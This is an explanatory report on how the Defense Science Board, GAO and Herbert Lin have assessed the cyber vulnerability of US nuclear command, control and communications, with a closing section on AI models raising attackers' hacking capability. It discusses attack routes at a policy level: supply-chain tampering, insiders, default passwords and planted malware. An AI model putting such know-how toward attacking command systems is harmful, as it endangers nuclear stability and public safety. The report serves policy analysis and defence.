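# Herbert Lin and US Assessments of the Cyber Vulnerability of Nuclear Command Systems

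## What is nuclear command, control and communications, and how could a cyber attack affect it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures and equipment that lets a government detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and get its orders to the forces that hold them. The American version consists of some 250 systems spread across the armed services, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). They include satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft and communication links. Much of the technology is older than the internet. The Pentagon is now replacing it with digital, networked equipment, which has increased concern that a hostile state could hack these systems to cut American leaders off from their nuclear weapons or deceive them about an attack.

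Three assessors have publicly examined that danger since 2013. The Defense Science Board, a group of independent advisers to the Secretary of Defense, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* in 2013. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has reported on the cyber security of American weapons. Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy at Stanford University, has written a book on the subject. Their findings also bear on whether the United States could credibly threaten the command systems of other nuclear states.

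### From warning to order

If another country launched missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of their engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then track them (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The United States wants both kinds of evidence before it concludes that an attack is under way. This use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles is called "dual phenomenology". It matters for cyber security because if an intruder corrupted only the satellite data, the radar data would contradict it. Software already does part of the detecting and tracking, but human operators still interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

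If the warning is confirmed, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and senior military officers. The conference has to be short because an intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes. Only the President can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may argue, but they must then transmit the order and carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces.

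The order travels as an "emergency action message" to missile silos, bombers and submarines. It can go out from the Pentagon's command center or from the Omaha headquarters of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. If an attack destroys these ground centers, aircraft take over. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, is a flying command post for the President. The E-6B, a modified Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines and can itself launch the land-based missiles. Public accounts differ even on fairly basic points. Cortino and Murphy write that one E-4B is always in the air, while Edelman (2026), in *The Three-Body Problem*, quotes a Pentagon handbook that describes one as ready to take off within minutes.

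Nuclear command, control and communications must meet two requirements, which the Pentagon calls "always" and "never". A valid presidential order must always get through, even during a nuclear war. A weapon must never go off, or leave its silo, by accident or without the President's authority. These requirements are in tension, because every extra check on whether an order is genuine makes a forgery less likely to succeed but adds another point where a genuine order could get stuck.

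Neither requirement covers a President who believes a false warning and issues a valid order. The order would get through and the crews would be right to obey it, but the outcome would be a catastrophe. The information that reaches the President therefore needs as much protection as the President's orders.

### What an intruder could do, and how

The simplest effect of a cyber attack would be to block messages, so that warnings do not reach leaders or orders do not reach forces. An accident in 2010 gives some idea of what this might look like. Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, recounts that launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for an hour because of an improperly installed circuit card. The episode shows that a small fault can interrupt the link to a whole group of missiles, but not that an outsider could cause such a fault on purpose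 or that the airborne backups would have failed too.

Corrupted information may be worse than a blocked channel, because the channel still appears to work and nobody may notice the change. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of lecture slides, Lin (2021) lists warning systems that report an attack that is not happening, warning systems that miss a real one, and planning data that someone has secretly changed. American warning systems have produced several false alarms of Soviet attack. Hackers caused none of them, but people in the chain of command still had to judge bad data.

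An attacker might also try to undermine trust in the system. In a scenario from Lin's article, one country plants malicious software on some of a rival's missiles or aircraft. During a crisis, it tells the rival what it has done, gives clues that lead to a few of the infected weapons, and says there are many more. The rival must then work out how much of the claim is true. Even if its other weapons work, its leaders can no longer count on them, and the attacker has achieved this with much less access than it claims to have.

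To do any of these things, an attacker first needs access. One route is remote, through a network connection, and the military does not control every such connection because NC3 relies partly on commercial infrastructure. Another is the supply chain, because aircraft, submarines and missiles contain electronics and software from many companies, and an attacker can tamper with a component at any of them and let the buyer install it. The SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020, worked roughly this way: intruders hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network-management program. A third route is through insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it or have been recruited. In his slides on the Pentagon's tests of its own weapons, Lin notes security measures that kept out remote users but did not stop insiders or "nearsiders", people who could get physically close to the equipment.

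Keeping nuclear systems off the internet blocks only some remote attacks. An isolated computer still needs new software and data, and whatever brings these in can also bring in malicious code. Lin gives the example of the machines that shape nuclear weapon components, which have no direct internet connection but must still be programmed and draw on databases. He adds that organisations often describe their critical networks as separate when they are not, and that careless staff create links to networks that are separate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) came to a similar view about nuclear facilities, concluding that isolation was meant to stop untargeted attacks and does not stop a determined adversary. A communications system cannot be fully isolated, because it needs links to other systems to work. Isolation also gives no protection against a part compromised before delivery or a technician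 working for an adversary.

Lin reports that many senior military leaders consider the cyber threat to the present NC3 system "fairly minimal" because the system is largely cut off from the rest of the military and civilian world, and he agrees with that reason. Its parts communicate over dedicated point-to-point wiring. But his source is 2019 testimony by General John Hyten, who was then in charge of Strategic Command, and outsiders have no test results to check it against.

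### Attack, espionage and the word "credible"

A cyber attack disrupts or alters a system or its data, while cyber espionage only copies information. Lin points out that both begin with the same break-in techniques and differ in what the intruder does afterwards. Until the intruder acts, the victim cannot tell which it is facing. In his slides, he imagines the United States finding a Russian or Chinese intrusion in its NC3 during a crisis. The intruder may only want reassurance that Washington is not preparing to use nuclear weapons, but Washington may conclude that the intruder is about to disable them.

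The distinction also affects how to interpret a discovered intrusion, which proves that someone got in but not that they could have shut anything down or meant to. Reports of "attacks" on military networks often leave those two points unclear.

"Credible" also needs care, because people use it for three claims that require quite different evidence. The most modest is that a weakness exists, which a red team (testers who play the attacker) can establish by finding one.

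The claim that an attacker could rely on exploiting a weakness goes much further than the claim that the weakness exists. The hidden access would have to survive every repair and software update until it was needed, then work the first time on a system the attacker had never been able to rehearse against in full. It would also have to work on enough of the system, because satellites, cables and aircraft offer separate paths for the same order, and a single submarine that receives its message can destroy a great many targets. Before attacking, a government would need to be almost certain that it had cut American forces off from their orders, and it could not get that certainty from a list of vulnerabilities.

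Finally, "credible" can mean that the other side would believe a threat to carry out the attack. Lin notes that states hide their offensive cyber capabilities for fear that a victim who learns of them will be able to negate them. A state might therefore have a capability that works but be unable to threaten anyone with it. A state with very little capability might still frighten its rival by bluffing, as in the scenario of the infected missiles. Evidence that an attack is credible in one sense is thus not evidence that it is credible in the others.

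### Replacing the old system

The main reason to replace NC3's old wiring, even if it protects the system, is age, which Edelman, a former under secretary of defense for policy, calls perhaps the biggest single strain on the system. Many components have outlasted their planned service lives, and manufacturers no longer make some of the parts. The main system for sending emergency action messages used 1970s-era floppy disks until about 2019. In 2019 Hyten told the Senate that NC3 was still reliable and effective, but that this would be in question within about a decade. Satellites also face more danger than they did when the United States last overhauled the system in the 1980s, since Russia and China have both tested anti-satellite weapons.

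Edelman grants that old technology happens to be much less open to attack through computer networks. The new design gives up some of that protection. In 2014 Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the military was moving from point-to-point wiring to a national network based on internet protocols. Lin thinks this change raises the risk more than newer components do, because engineers have already fitted many modern components into the old wiring without losing its isolation. He also expects the new system to do more and therefore be more complex, with more code and more connections that could contain flaws. But a fresh start lets designers replace the current patchwork with a coherent system. Keeping the old equipment also carries a risk, because a system that breaks down for lack of spare parts fails the "always" requirement even if nobody attacks it.

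As of 2026, the work is far from finished. The status of the main replacements is as follows, according to Edelman, Cortino and Murphy, and the Congressional Research Service.

| In service now | What it does | Replacement | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIRS satellites | Detect missile launches | Next-Gen OPIR satellites | First launch slipped to 2026; two polar satellites have a 2028 launch date |
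| AEHF satellites | Carry communications hardened against nuclear effects | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | In development, with first operations projected by 2032 |
| E-4B aircraft | Command post for the President | E-4C | Sierra Nevada Corporation won the contract in 2024; Edelman finds no date for entry into service, Cortino and Murphy give the mid to late 2030s |
| E-6B aircraft | Relays orders to submarines; can launch land-based missiles | E-130J, for the submarine task only | Cortino and Murphy expect it in the late 2020s; the Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy is extending the E-6B's life to fiscal year 2038 |

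The Congressional Budget Office estimated that maintaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Strategic Command has had overall responsibility for the system since 2018, but the individual services still buy the equipment. Old and new parts will have to work side by side for some years, and an assessment of the 2019 system's security will apply less and less to the one in use.

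Congress requires the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year, and in 2021 it demanded a plan to fix the problems identified in the first assessment. Lin suggests that the results may have worried legislators, though he and others who work from public documents can only guess.

### What the three assessors could see

The 24 members of the Defense Science Board's task force spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings, some from the intelligence agencies, before they stopped collecting information in August 2012. They sorted attackers into tiers by skill and resources, and they looked at military systems in general, with nuclear forces as one concern among several. The published report is unclassified, so it gives the Board's conclusions but leaves out any secret evidence behind them. It does not necessarily represent the Pentagon's official position.

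GAO works for Congress and can obtain documents and interviews from the departments it audits. Its 2018 report on weapon systems drew on the results of the Pentagon's own security tests, which are about the most direct evidence on the public record. The public version of the report does not identify the systems that the testers broke into, so readers cannot tell which of them, if any, belong to NC3.

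Lin holds a doctorate in physics from MIT. He worked on defense policy and arms control for the House Armed Services Committee from 1986 to 1990, then directed studies on technology and public policy at the National Research Council until 2014, when he moved to Stanford. His subject is the whole nuclear enterprise, which includes NC3, the laboratories and factories that make the weapons, and the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carry them. His 2021 article is based on congressional testimony, official publications and press reports, and cites no classified tests. He acknowledges that few specifics of the new NC3 design are public, and that the people running the programme may already be doing what he recommends.

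## What did the Defense Science Board find in 2013 and 2017?

In May 2011 William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked the Defense Science Board how to make military systems resilient to cyber attack and how to measure that resilience. The 18-month study produced seven recommendations. After searching businesses, universities and government for several months, the board's task force concluded that nobody had a metric that could determine or predict how secure a system was. It also warned that many tests can reveal a weakness but none will ever prove that a system is secure.

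### Six tiers of attacker

The task force ranked attackers mainly by what they can do with flaws in a system. Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit flaws that are already public, and those in Tiers III and IV discover new ones. Those in Tiers V and VI create flaws in systems that were otherwise well protected. The Board thought this could take years and billions of dollars, and named the United States, China and Russia as examples of the few countries able to do it.

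| Tier | What the attacker can do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| I | Use malicious code that other people wrote | An infected email from an unknown sender |
| II | Build tools to exploit publicly known flaws | An infected email that appears to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | Find and use unknown flaws | Theft of company data to sell to criminals |
| IV | Do the same with large, well-funded teams, criminal or state | Flame, a complex computer virus disclosed in 2012 |
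| V | Tamper with products during design, manufacture or delivery | Malicious code that lies dormant until the attacker needs it |
| VI | Combine cyber tools with spies, bribery and physical access, in many operations at once | Soviet bugging of American typewriters |

A top-tier state usually chooses the simplest method that works, to hide among ordinary intrusions and keep its best techniques secret. The victim of a crude break-in can therefore infer little about how capable the intruder is.

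The typewriters are the Board's fullest example of top-tier work. Between 1976 and 1984, the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad received 16 IBM typewriters in which Soviet technicians had replaced a part with a lookalike. The lookalike transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped them off, and about 25 engineers from the National Security Agency (NSA) still had to use X-rays to find the device. The Board thought a modern version was very feasible. An altered chip could pass every test and then disable its system when it received a particular input.

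The operation shows that a state can get altered hardware into a guarded American building and keep it there for years. But its purpose was espionage, and the typewriters kept working normally. Disabling a command link at a chosen moment would be harder, and the Board gave no example of anyone doing that to a nuclear system.

### The missing assessment

Some of the Board's evidence came from the Pentagon's own exercises. Small red teams, with little time and with tools that anyone could download, disrupted their opponents so badly that the organisers typically had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. The teams always got into Pentagon networks using Tier I and II methods. The Board reasoned that if a few clever people could do this in a few days, a determined state could do much worse.

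That is a good argument about ordinary military networks, but it does not apply directly to nuclear command. The Board did not identify any nuclear system among those the red teams defeated. NC3's dedicated wiring also lacks many of the connections that low-tier methods exploit.

The Board's finding about nuclear forces was more limited. The Pentagon regularly evaluated them for reliability and readiness, but nobody had assessed most of the systems end to end against a Tier V-VI attack. A 2007 Air Force study had looked at parts of the problem for land-based missiles, but the Board did not consider it a complete assessment. The published finding is therefore that the Pentagon lacked assurance. It is not evidence that anyone had found a way in, or that the systems would have failed a full assessment.

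Testing each component separately would not have shown whether an order would get through. A radio, a message-processing computer and a submarine's receiver might each pass, but a flaw in how they exchange data could still block the order.

The Board also broadened the meaning of "survivability" to include withstanding a Tier V-VI cyber attack. Planners had traditionally called nuclear command and forces survivable if they could withstand a massive nuclear strike, including the electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics, and still retaliate. Cyber attacks pose a different engineering problem. Having spare command posts in distant places helps against bombs, but one flaw could disable every post if they all run the same software.

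To meet the new standard, the Board wanted the Secretary of Defense to make US Strategic Command responsible for keeping NC3, and the bombers, submarines and missiles it controls, available during a Tier V-VI attack. This included attacks through suppliers and insiders as well as networks. The Board estimated that this work, together with protecting some conventional forces, would take three to five years and cost more than $500 million a year.

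Although the Board also wrote that nobody could defend with confidence against the most sophisticated attacks, it proposed protecting a part of the military against them, but only a small part. For conventional forces, it suggested isolating perhaps 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds and giving them no other mission. Such a force would be slightly less capable on a normal day but far more capable during a cyber attack.

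### The thin line

Four years later, a second Defense Science Board task force developed this idea in *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017), after a two-year study of how to discourage cyber attacks on the United States, including attacks on its power grid and elections. The members expected that for at least the next decade Russia and China would be able to do more damage to American infrastructure than the country could prevent. The United States would therefore have to rely on the threat of retaliation, which would be empty if the same cyber attack could disable the weapons needed to retaliate.

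The task force proposed a "thin line" of forces that would still work after an all-out cyber attack by a major power. It would include nuclear weapons, some long-range conventional weapons such as submarine-launched cruise missiles, offensive cyber capabilities, and the communications and electricity supplies that these forces depend on. The task force conceded that no one can be confident a stored cyber weapon will work later. It also accepted that the rest of the military would suffer significant disruption in a war with Russia or China.

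Some officials use the term more narrowly. In Breaking Defense's *Congress Fears DoD Not Prepared For NC3 Cyber Attacks* (2020), Air Force Lieutenant General James Dawkins describes the thin line as the last communication links and equipment that will be there "during our worst day". His definition includes the means of sending an order but not the weapons that would carry it out.

The Defense Science Board considered even "a perception of vulnerability" in the strike forces of its thin line to be "dangerous and destabilizing". If Russian leaders believed they could disable American conventional and cyber forces through a network, they would be tempted to do it early in a crisis, since a cyber attack causes no direct casualties or visible damage and may look like a low-risk first move. American leaders who feared this would be tempted to use those forces before they lost them. If the Russian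 attack came first and worked, the President might have to decide about nuclear weapons much sooner. Both sides would face these temptations even if the weakness were imaginary. The Board based this view on reasoning about incentives and cited no past crisis that had unfolded this way.

The United States therefore did not need to be completely certain of its own systems. The Board advised leaders to focus first on making an adversary less confident that an attack would work. One way was to build variety into the thin line, with different suppliers, backup systems on separate channels, and even old electromechanical parts, so that an attacker could not disable everything through one flaw.

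The Board also advised that new nuclear systems "should not be networked by default", because every connection gives an attacker another possible way in. This wording allows connections that a mission needs, but whoever wants to add one has to show that the mission needs it.

The Board proposed a permanent red team at the NSA to find the remaining weaknesses, independent of whoever ran the systems it tested. The team would imitate Russia and China, consider attacks through suppliers and insiders as well as remote access, and examine new systems before the Pentagon invested in them. The Navy already had a similar programme to protect its ballistic missile submarines.

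Finally, the Board wanted the head of Strategic Command to state every year how confident he was that the nuclear deterrent would work despite a top-tier cyber attack, and give the technical basis for that judgment. The government already assessed every year whether its nuclear weapons were reliable. A similar statement about cyber security would make one officer answerable for a question that nobody had fully investigated as of 2013. It would still be a judgment, since the earlier task force had found no way to measure resilience directly.

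### What became law

In December 2017, ten months after the Board's report, Congress began requiring a yearly assessment of the nuclear command and control system's cyber resilience. Under section 499 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command must conduct it jointly. The version of the law on FindLaw, current as of January 2024, requires each commander to state a "degree of confidence" in the deterrent, and its wording is nearly the same as the Board's. It also requires senior Pentagon officials to brief Congress every quarter on any intrusion or anomaly in NC3, or to report that there was none. These requirements expire at the end of 2032.

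The red team became the Strategic Cybersecurity Program, which existed by January 2021 and now has its own section of the U.S. Code. Its office is in the NSA, as the Board wanted. It covers the three parts of the Board's thin line (nuclear forces, some long-range conventional strikes and offensive cyber operations) and missile defense of the US homeland. According to the copy of the law in PolicyRisk's *Strategic Cybersecurity Program*, updated in April 2026, the program manager must conduct "end-to-end vulnerability assessments" of these missions and review the plans for new systems before full development begins. The law requires the kind of assessment that the Board found missing in 2013. It is less clear that the program has the independence the Board had in mind, because the head of Strategic Command, whose systems it tests, is a member.

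Since the results are classified, outsiders cannot tell how well any of this has worked. Breaking Defense reported in December 2020 that the first yearly assessment had alarmed Congress, but its main evidence was the demand for a plan to fix the problems. Officials declined to comment. A separate classified review of NC3 by the Pentagon's testing office provides somewhat better evidence. In 2019 that office disclosed that it had briefed the department's top leaders on the results, and that the results had led to "a significant increase in focus". Leaders would be unlikely to react that way if the review had found nothing wrong. They might have learned of a serious vulnerability, or only that much of the system had never been checked.

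Congress has continued to add requirements. A team of senior officers, described in notes to section 499 in the U.S. Code, must design better cyber defenses for NC3, partly on the principle of "zero trust", which means not trusting users or devices merely because they are already inside the network. The team is due to disband in October 2028 unless the Secretary of Defense extends it.

The advice about networking seems to have had less influence. Dawkins said in 2020 that the next generation of NC3 "must be linked" with a wider military project to connect all sensors to all weapons. Matteucci (2021), in *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, points out that the Pentagon's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters called for NC3 that could operate on "internet-like networks". Both statements treat connection as a goal, though neither means that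 designers will connect everything by default.

### Planning for a compromised system

Matteucci wrote the paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit organisation that does research for the Pentagon, after interviewing specialists and visiting Strategic Command. Matteucci's main objection to the 2017 report is that it relies too heavily on deterrence. In 2018 the United States declared that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command system. Matteucci accepts that this might deter an open, large-scale attack. But a state that secretly plants a flaw in a component during peacetime has much less to fear. The victim may never find the flaw or learn who put it there. Even if it does, it may not be able to tell whether the flaw was meant for espionage or sabotage, and a threat to start a nuclear war over such a discovery is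 hard to believe.

More precise threats would also create problems. The United States might have to reveal sensitive details of its systems to list the intrusions it would punish, and it would lose credibility if it then failed to act. Matteucci concludes that military doctrine should assume adversaries will compromise parts of NC3 and focus on keeping the whole system working when they do.

A government that openly expects intruders in its nuclear command system could appear vulnerable, which might invite the danger that the Board described. Matteucci replies that NC3 need not be wholly secure or wholly insecure. A rival that gets into some parts of the system still has to expect retaliation if enough of the other parts work, and a country that has visibly prepared for intrusions may be more convincing than one that claims to have kept everyone out.

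The Board and Matteucci disagree less than they first appear to. The Board had also given up on perfect defenses, and Matteucci recommends protecting a thin line if there is not enough money to protect everything. The Board also acknowledged that the United States should not expect to deter cyber attacks on its military during a major war. They disagree about intrusions in peacetime, where Matteucci has the stronger case, since the Board itself described American efforts to deter cyber attacks up to 2017 as "largely reactive and not effective".

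But Matteucci does not show how Russian or Chinese leaders would interpret an open admission that NC3 will be compromised. They would hear about the weakness, while much of the evidence that the system could cope with it would remain classified. The approach also works better for sending orders than for warning of an attack. An order needs only one working path to reach a submarine. If one warning system reports an attack and another does not, leaders would know that something is wrong, but they would still have to decide within minutes which one to believe. Matteucci recognises this problem and recommends preparing to operate with incomplete or incorrect information, but this does not solve it.

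### Has AI increased the number of capable attackers?

In 2013 the Defense Science Board believed American deterrence would remain viable "only because" Tier V-VI attackers were a few states with much to lose, and because the United States could identify who was behind an attack that threatened its existence. A terrorist group with the same abilities might not care about retaliation. By 2017 the Board already thought almost any actor with substantial resources could build or buy the means to attack parts of America's civilian infrastructure. AI could make those means available to even more actors.

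The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns the lower and middle tiers. In April the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. In the Board's scheme, the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack separates Tier II from Tier I, and the ability to find unknown flaws marks the start of Tier III.

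AI has since discovered new weaknesses, which is Tier III-IV work. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so the public cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect any part of NC3.

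The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. That description fits Tiers I and II, which were already inexpensive in 2013, when the Board noted that ready-made attack kits cost between $40 and $4,000.

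None of this shows that more attackers have reached Tiers V and VI. An AI model that writes malicious code does not give its user a spy in a chip factory or years of access to a military supplier. The Board may therefore still be right that only a few states can do such things.

The boundary between Tiers IV and V looks less likely to hold, though. Some supply-chain attacks, such as the one on SolarWinds, only require the attacker to alter software before customers install it. If AI makes it easier to break into software companies, a capable criminal group might be able to do some of what the Board attributed only to states.

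AI may also weaken the other half of the Board's premise, that the United States would know who had attacked it. Top-tier states already hide among less skilled intruders, and a rise in ordinary attacks gives them more cover. The Board was confident about attribution because an attack on the scale it envisioned would need extensive planning and several routes, which usually leave clues. A single flaw hidden in an NC3 component might leave far fewer clues.

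## What has the Government Accountability Office found, and how much of it concerns nuclear command?

GAO's best-known finding on this subject is that Pentagon testers broke into nearly all the new weapons they tested. The weapons' names are secret, so the public cannot tell whether any of them is part of NC3. GAO has also criticised how the agency responsible for nuclear warheads manages cyber risk, but warheads are not part of NC3. GAO's public reports on NC3 itself mostly concern upkeep, schedules and oversight.

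### Tests of new weapons

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is based on the results of cyber security tests that the Pentagon ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and on interviews with officials from nine programme offices, which manage the development and purchase of particular weapons. GAO chose the nine by judgement, to cover every service and include weapons with many connections to others, so the interviews illustrate problems but cannot show how common they are. The test results are better evidence of that. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had flaws serious enough to threaten the weapon's mission.

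In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, although one test official told GAO that such times mean little, since a real attacker could spend months trying. Several teams were able to use default passwords they found on the internet because nobody had changed them.

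The defenders often failed to notice the teams' activity. One team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In a nuclear crisis, such confusion could be as dangerous as the break-in, because leaders would need to know quickly whether a fault or an attack had cut a communications link.

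Some flaws remained unfixed after assessments had found them. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses identified in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the remaining ones to take control of the system. Officials blamed contractor error.

Some programme officials thought the tests were unrealistic, and one office complained that the testers had more information and access than a real attacker would. Test organisations and the NSA replied that real attackers do not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra help let a short test imitate a more capable opponent. That reply is fair for a state that can spend years stealing designs, but it assumes that the theft succeeds. Although inside information does not explain why default passwords worked, a test that begins with it can show that a weakness exists without showing that a foreign government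 could find the same weakness from outside and rely on it in a war.

The tests were also limited in ways that may have caused them to miss flaws. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. Testers mostly stayed below the highest of the Pentagon's four attacker levels (nascent, limited, moderate and advanced). They generally did not target industrial control systems, such as those that run a ship's engines, or look for counterfeit parts. One team could not attack a contractor's corporate network that the weapon used. GAO concluded that the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total. However, most of these weapons were still in development, and engineers may have fixed some flaws before the weapons entered service.

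The test reports GAO selected could have included one on an NC3 system, because GAO counts radios and satellites as weapon systems and deliberately chose reports on different types of equipment, including communication systems. But even a confirmed break-in at one NC3 terminal would not show that an attacker could stop a presidential order, which can travel by several routes.

To judge that, testers would have to examine the whole mission. GAO found that the Pentagon mainly tested systems one at a time and had only begun, in two unnamed mission areas, to study how a weakness in one could affect the others. The Defense Science Board had found much the same problem in nuclear forces. Secrecy made the problem harder to fix. Officials in charge of one heavily connected weapon told GAO that classification rules kept them from learning about flaws in the systems it connected to. If similar rules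 apply within NC3, the people protecting one part may not know how vulnerable the connected parts are.

### The agency responsible for warheads

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains and modernises American nuclear warheads and bombs. Seven contractors run its eight laboratories and production sites. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked the agency's documents against six practices that federal guidance recommends for managing cyber risk. The review covered ordinary computers, including those used to design weapons; "operational technology", meaning factory equipment and building controls; and "nuclear weapons IT", the digital parts inside a weapon or in contact with it.

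The table gives the results as of spring 2022. GAO did not score the contractors on factory equipment or nuclear weapons IT, because NNSA had not yet given them rules for either.

| Practice | Ordinary computers: NNSA | Ordinary computers: contractors with full marks | Factory equipment: NNSA | Nuclear weapons IT: NNSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for cyber risk | Full | 2 of 7 | Incomplete | Full |
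| Maintain a risk strategy | Full | 4 of 7 | Incomplete | No action |
| Keep policies and plans current | Partial | 7 of 7 | Incomplete, some steps taken | In progress |
| Assess risks across the organisation | Full | 7 of 7 | Incomplete, some steps taken | In progress |
| Identify security controls that several systems can share | Full | 7 of 7 | Incomplete | In progress |
| Monitor risks continuously | Partial | 0 of 7 | Incomplete | In progress |

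The factories did worst. NNSA officials estimated that the sites had more than 200,000 pieces of operational technology, but had no overall plan for securing the equipment. Suppliers were another weak point, since three of the seven contractors did not think they had to oversee their subcontractors' cyber security. GAO cited press reports of a May 2021 ransomware attack on Sol Oriens, an NNSA subcontractor, after which invoices and descriptions of research projects appeared online. The company said it had no indication that the attackers had obtained classified information.

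These findings are about management. GAO's auditors reviewed documents and interviewed officials, but did not try to break into any systems. A missing strategy makes an organisation more likely to overlook a flaw, but it does not show that an intruder could disable a warhead. The findings also contain very little about NC3, because GAO's definition of nuclear weapons IT does not cover the missiles and aircraft that carry the weapons, or the satellites and radios that carry orders to them.

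GAO now lists all nine of its recommendations to NNSA as implemented, based on documents such as a September 2023 cyber strategy for nuclear weapons IT and a security directive revised a year later. The documents show that NNSA now has the rules it lacked in 2022, but not how well the sites follow them.

Staffing may be a problem for NNSA's cyber security work. According to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026), GAO reported in October 2026 that NNSA had lost more staff than it had recently gained and had cut back its oversight of nuclear material security. That finding was not about cyber security, but in 2022 NNSA officials blamed hiring difficulties for delays in protecting nuclear weapons IT.

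### GAO's reports on NC3

The public version of GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017) is a short summary of classified briefings to congressional staff. It deals mainly with the Air Force, which is responsible for most NC3 systems and pays for about 70 percent of them. Air Force officials said they now understood the short-term needs of the 62 component systems in their part of NC3, but lacked the resources to plan for the long term.

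GAO also examined eight programmes to replace or improve NC3 equipment, including communication terminals and very-low-frequency radio receivers. Four had such tight schedules that any technical problem could delay them. Two planned to start development without first completing an engineering review of whether their requirements were feasible and affordable. The summary contains no findings about cyber security.

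GAO's classified work may go further. In February 2014, about a year after the Defense Science Board's first report, GAO issued a classified report on NC3. According to its public title, the Pentagon needed to better assess overall system performance and address "operational gaps". That fits the Board's complaint that nobody had tested nuclear systems end to end. But the title does not mention cyber attacks, and the gaps may have been unrelated to them.

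Later GAO reports followed up on the Pentagon's classified 2015 review of NC3, which had made 13 recommendations to address scattered responsibility, poor management of equipment over its lifetime, and a lack of training. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2018) found that Pentagon guidance still did not reflect changes in who oversaw NC3 or explain how the oversight groups should work together. The Pentagon agreed to correct this. Sixteen months later, *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2020) described further progress on the recommendations, but also difficulty in keeping nuclear systems working.

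Unclear authority is also, indirectly, a cyber security problem, because when a flaw affects equipment belonging to several services, someone needs the authority to make all of them fix it.

### Does old technology protect nuclear weapons and their command?

GAO's most widely reported finding about NC3 concerned its age. In a May 2016 review of outdated government computers, GAO reported that the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which sends messages to nuclear forces, ran on a 1970s IBM computer and used eight-inch floppy disks. Spare parts were hard to find. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state digital storage in June 2019. Later that year, the commander of the squadron that maintained the system told the trade publication C4ISRNET that the system's age helped keep it secure because a machine without an internet address can't be hacked.

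NNSA officials make a similar argument about warheads. In GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), they said the older designs now in the stockpile generally contain little digital technology at risk. Newer weapons, due to start entering the stockpile after 2030, may contain more. NNSA was working on two of these, the W87-1 and the W93.

The argument is stronger for warheads than for command systems. A part with no software cannot run malicious code. The officials' conclusion came from preliminary reviews. As of May 2023, NNSA had no inventory of nuclear weapons IT, no official definition of it, and no realistic models of how someone might attack a weapon. But it did have detailed information on every component, which gave it some basis for its view of the oldest designs. The argument is less clear-cut for modified versions of old weapons. GAO's example of nuclear weapons IT is the control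 unit in the B61-12, a version of a bomb that NNSA counts among its older designs.

Even a warhead with no software depends on modern equipment. NNSA uses data from thousands of testing devices to judge whether its weapons are reliable. An intruder who corrupted those data might hide a defect or make a sound weapon look faulty without touching the weapon.

The old messaging system, by contrast, was a computer that ran software. Isolation protected it, but malicious code could still get in on a floppy disk. An attacker would need to tamper with the disk before it arrived or recruit someone at the site, which would rule out most hackers but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service.

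GAO noted in its 2018 report that attackers can also get in through radio and radar receivers, which officials who felt safe without an internet connection tended to overlook. NC3 needs both kinds of receiver. GAO gave no example of anyone using one to break into a nuclear system, and a receiver that handles only a few simple signals would presumably give an attacker few options.

Whatever protection age provides may be lost when old systems are replaced gradually. GAO warned that older weapons can endanger newer ones connected to them, because the older weapons were mostly designed with little thought to cyber security. An old machine that was safe on its own could become the weakest part of a network. Security updates can also be slow. Officials from one weapon programme said they were supposed to install them within 21 days, but fully testing one could take months.

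### The record in 2026

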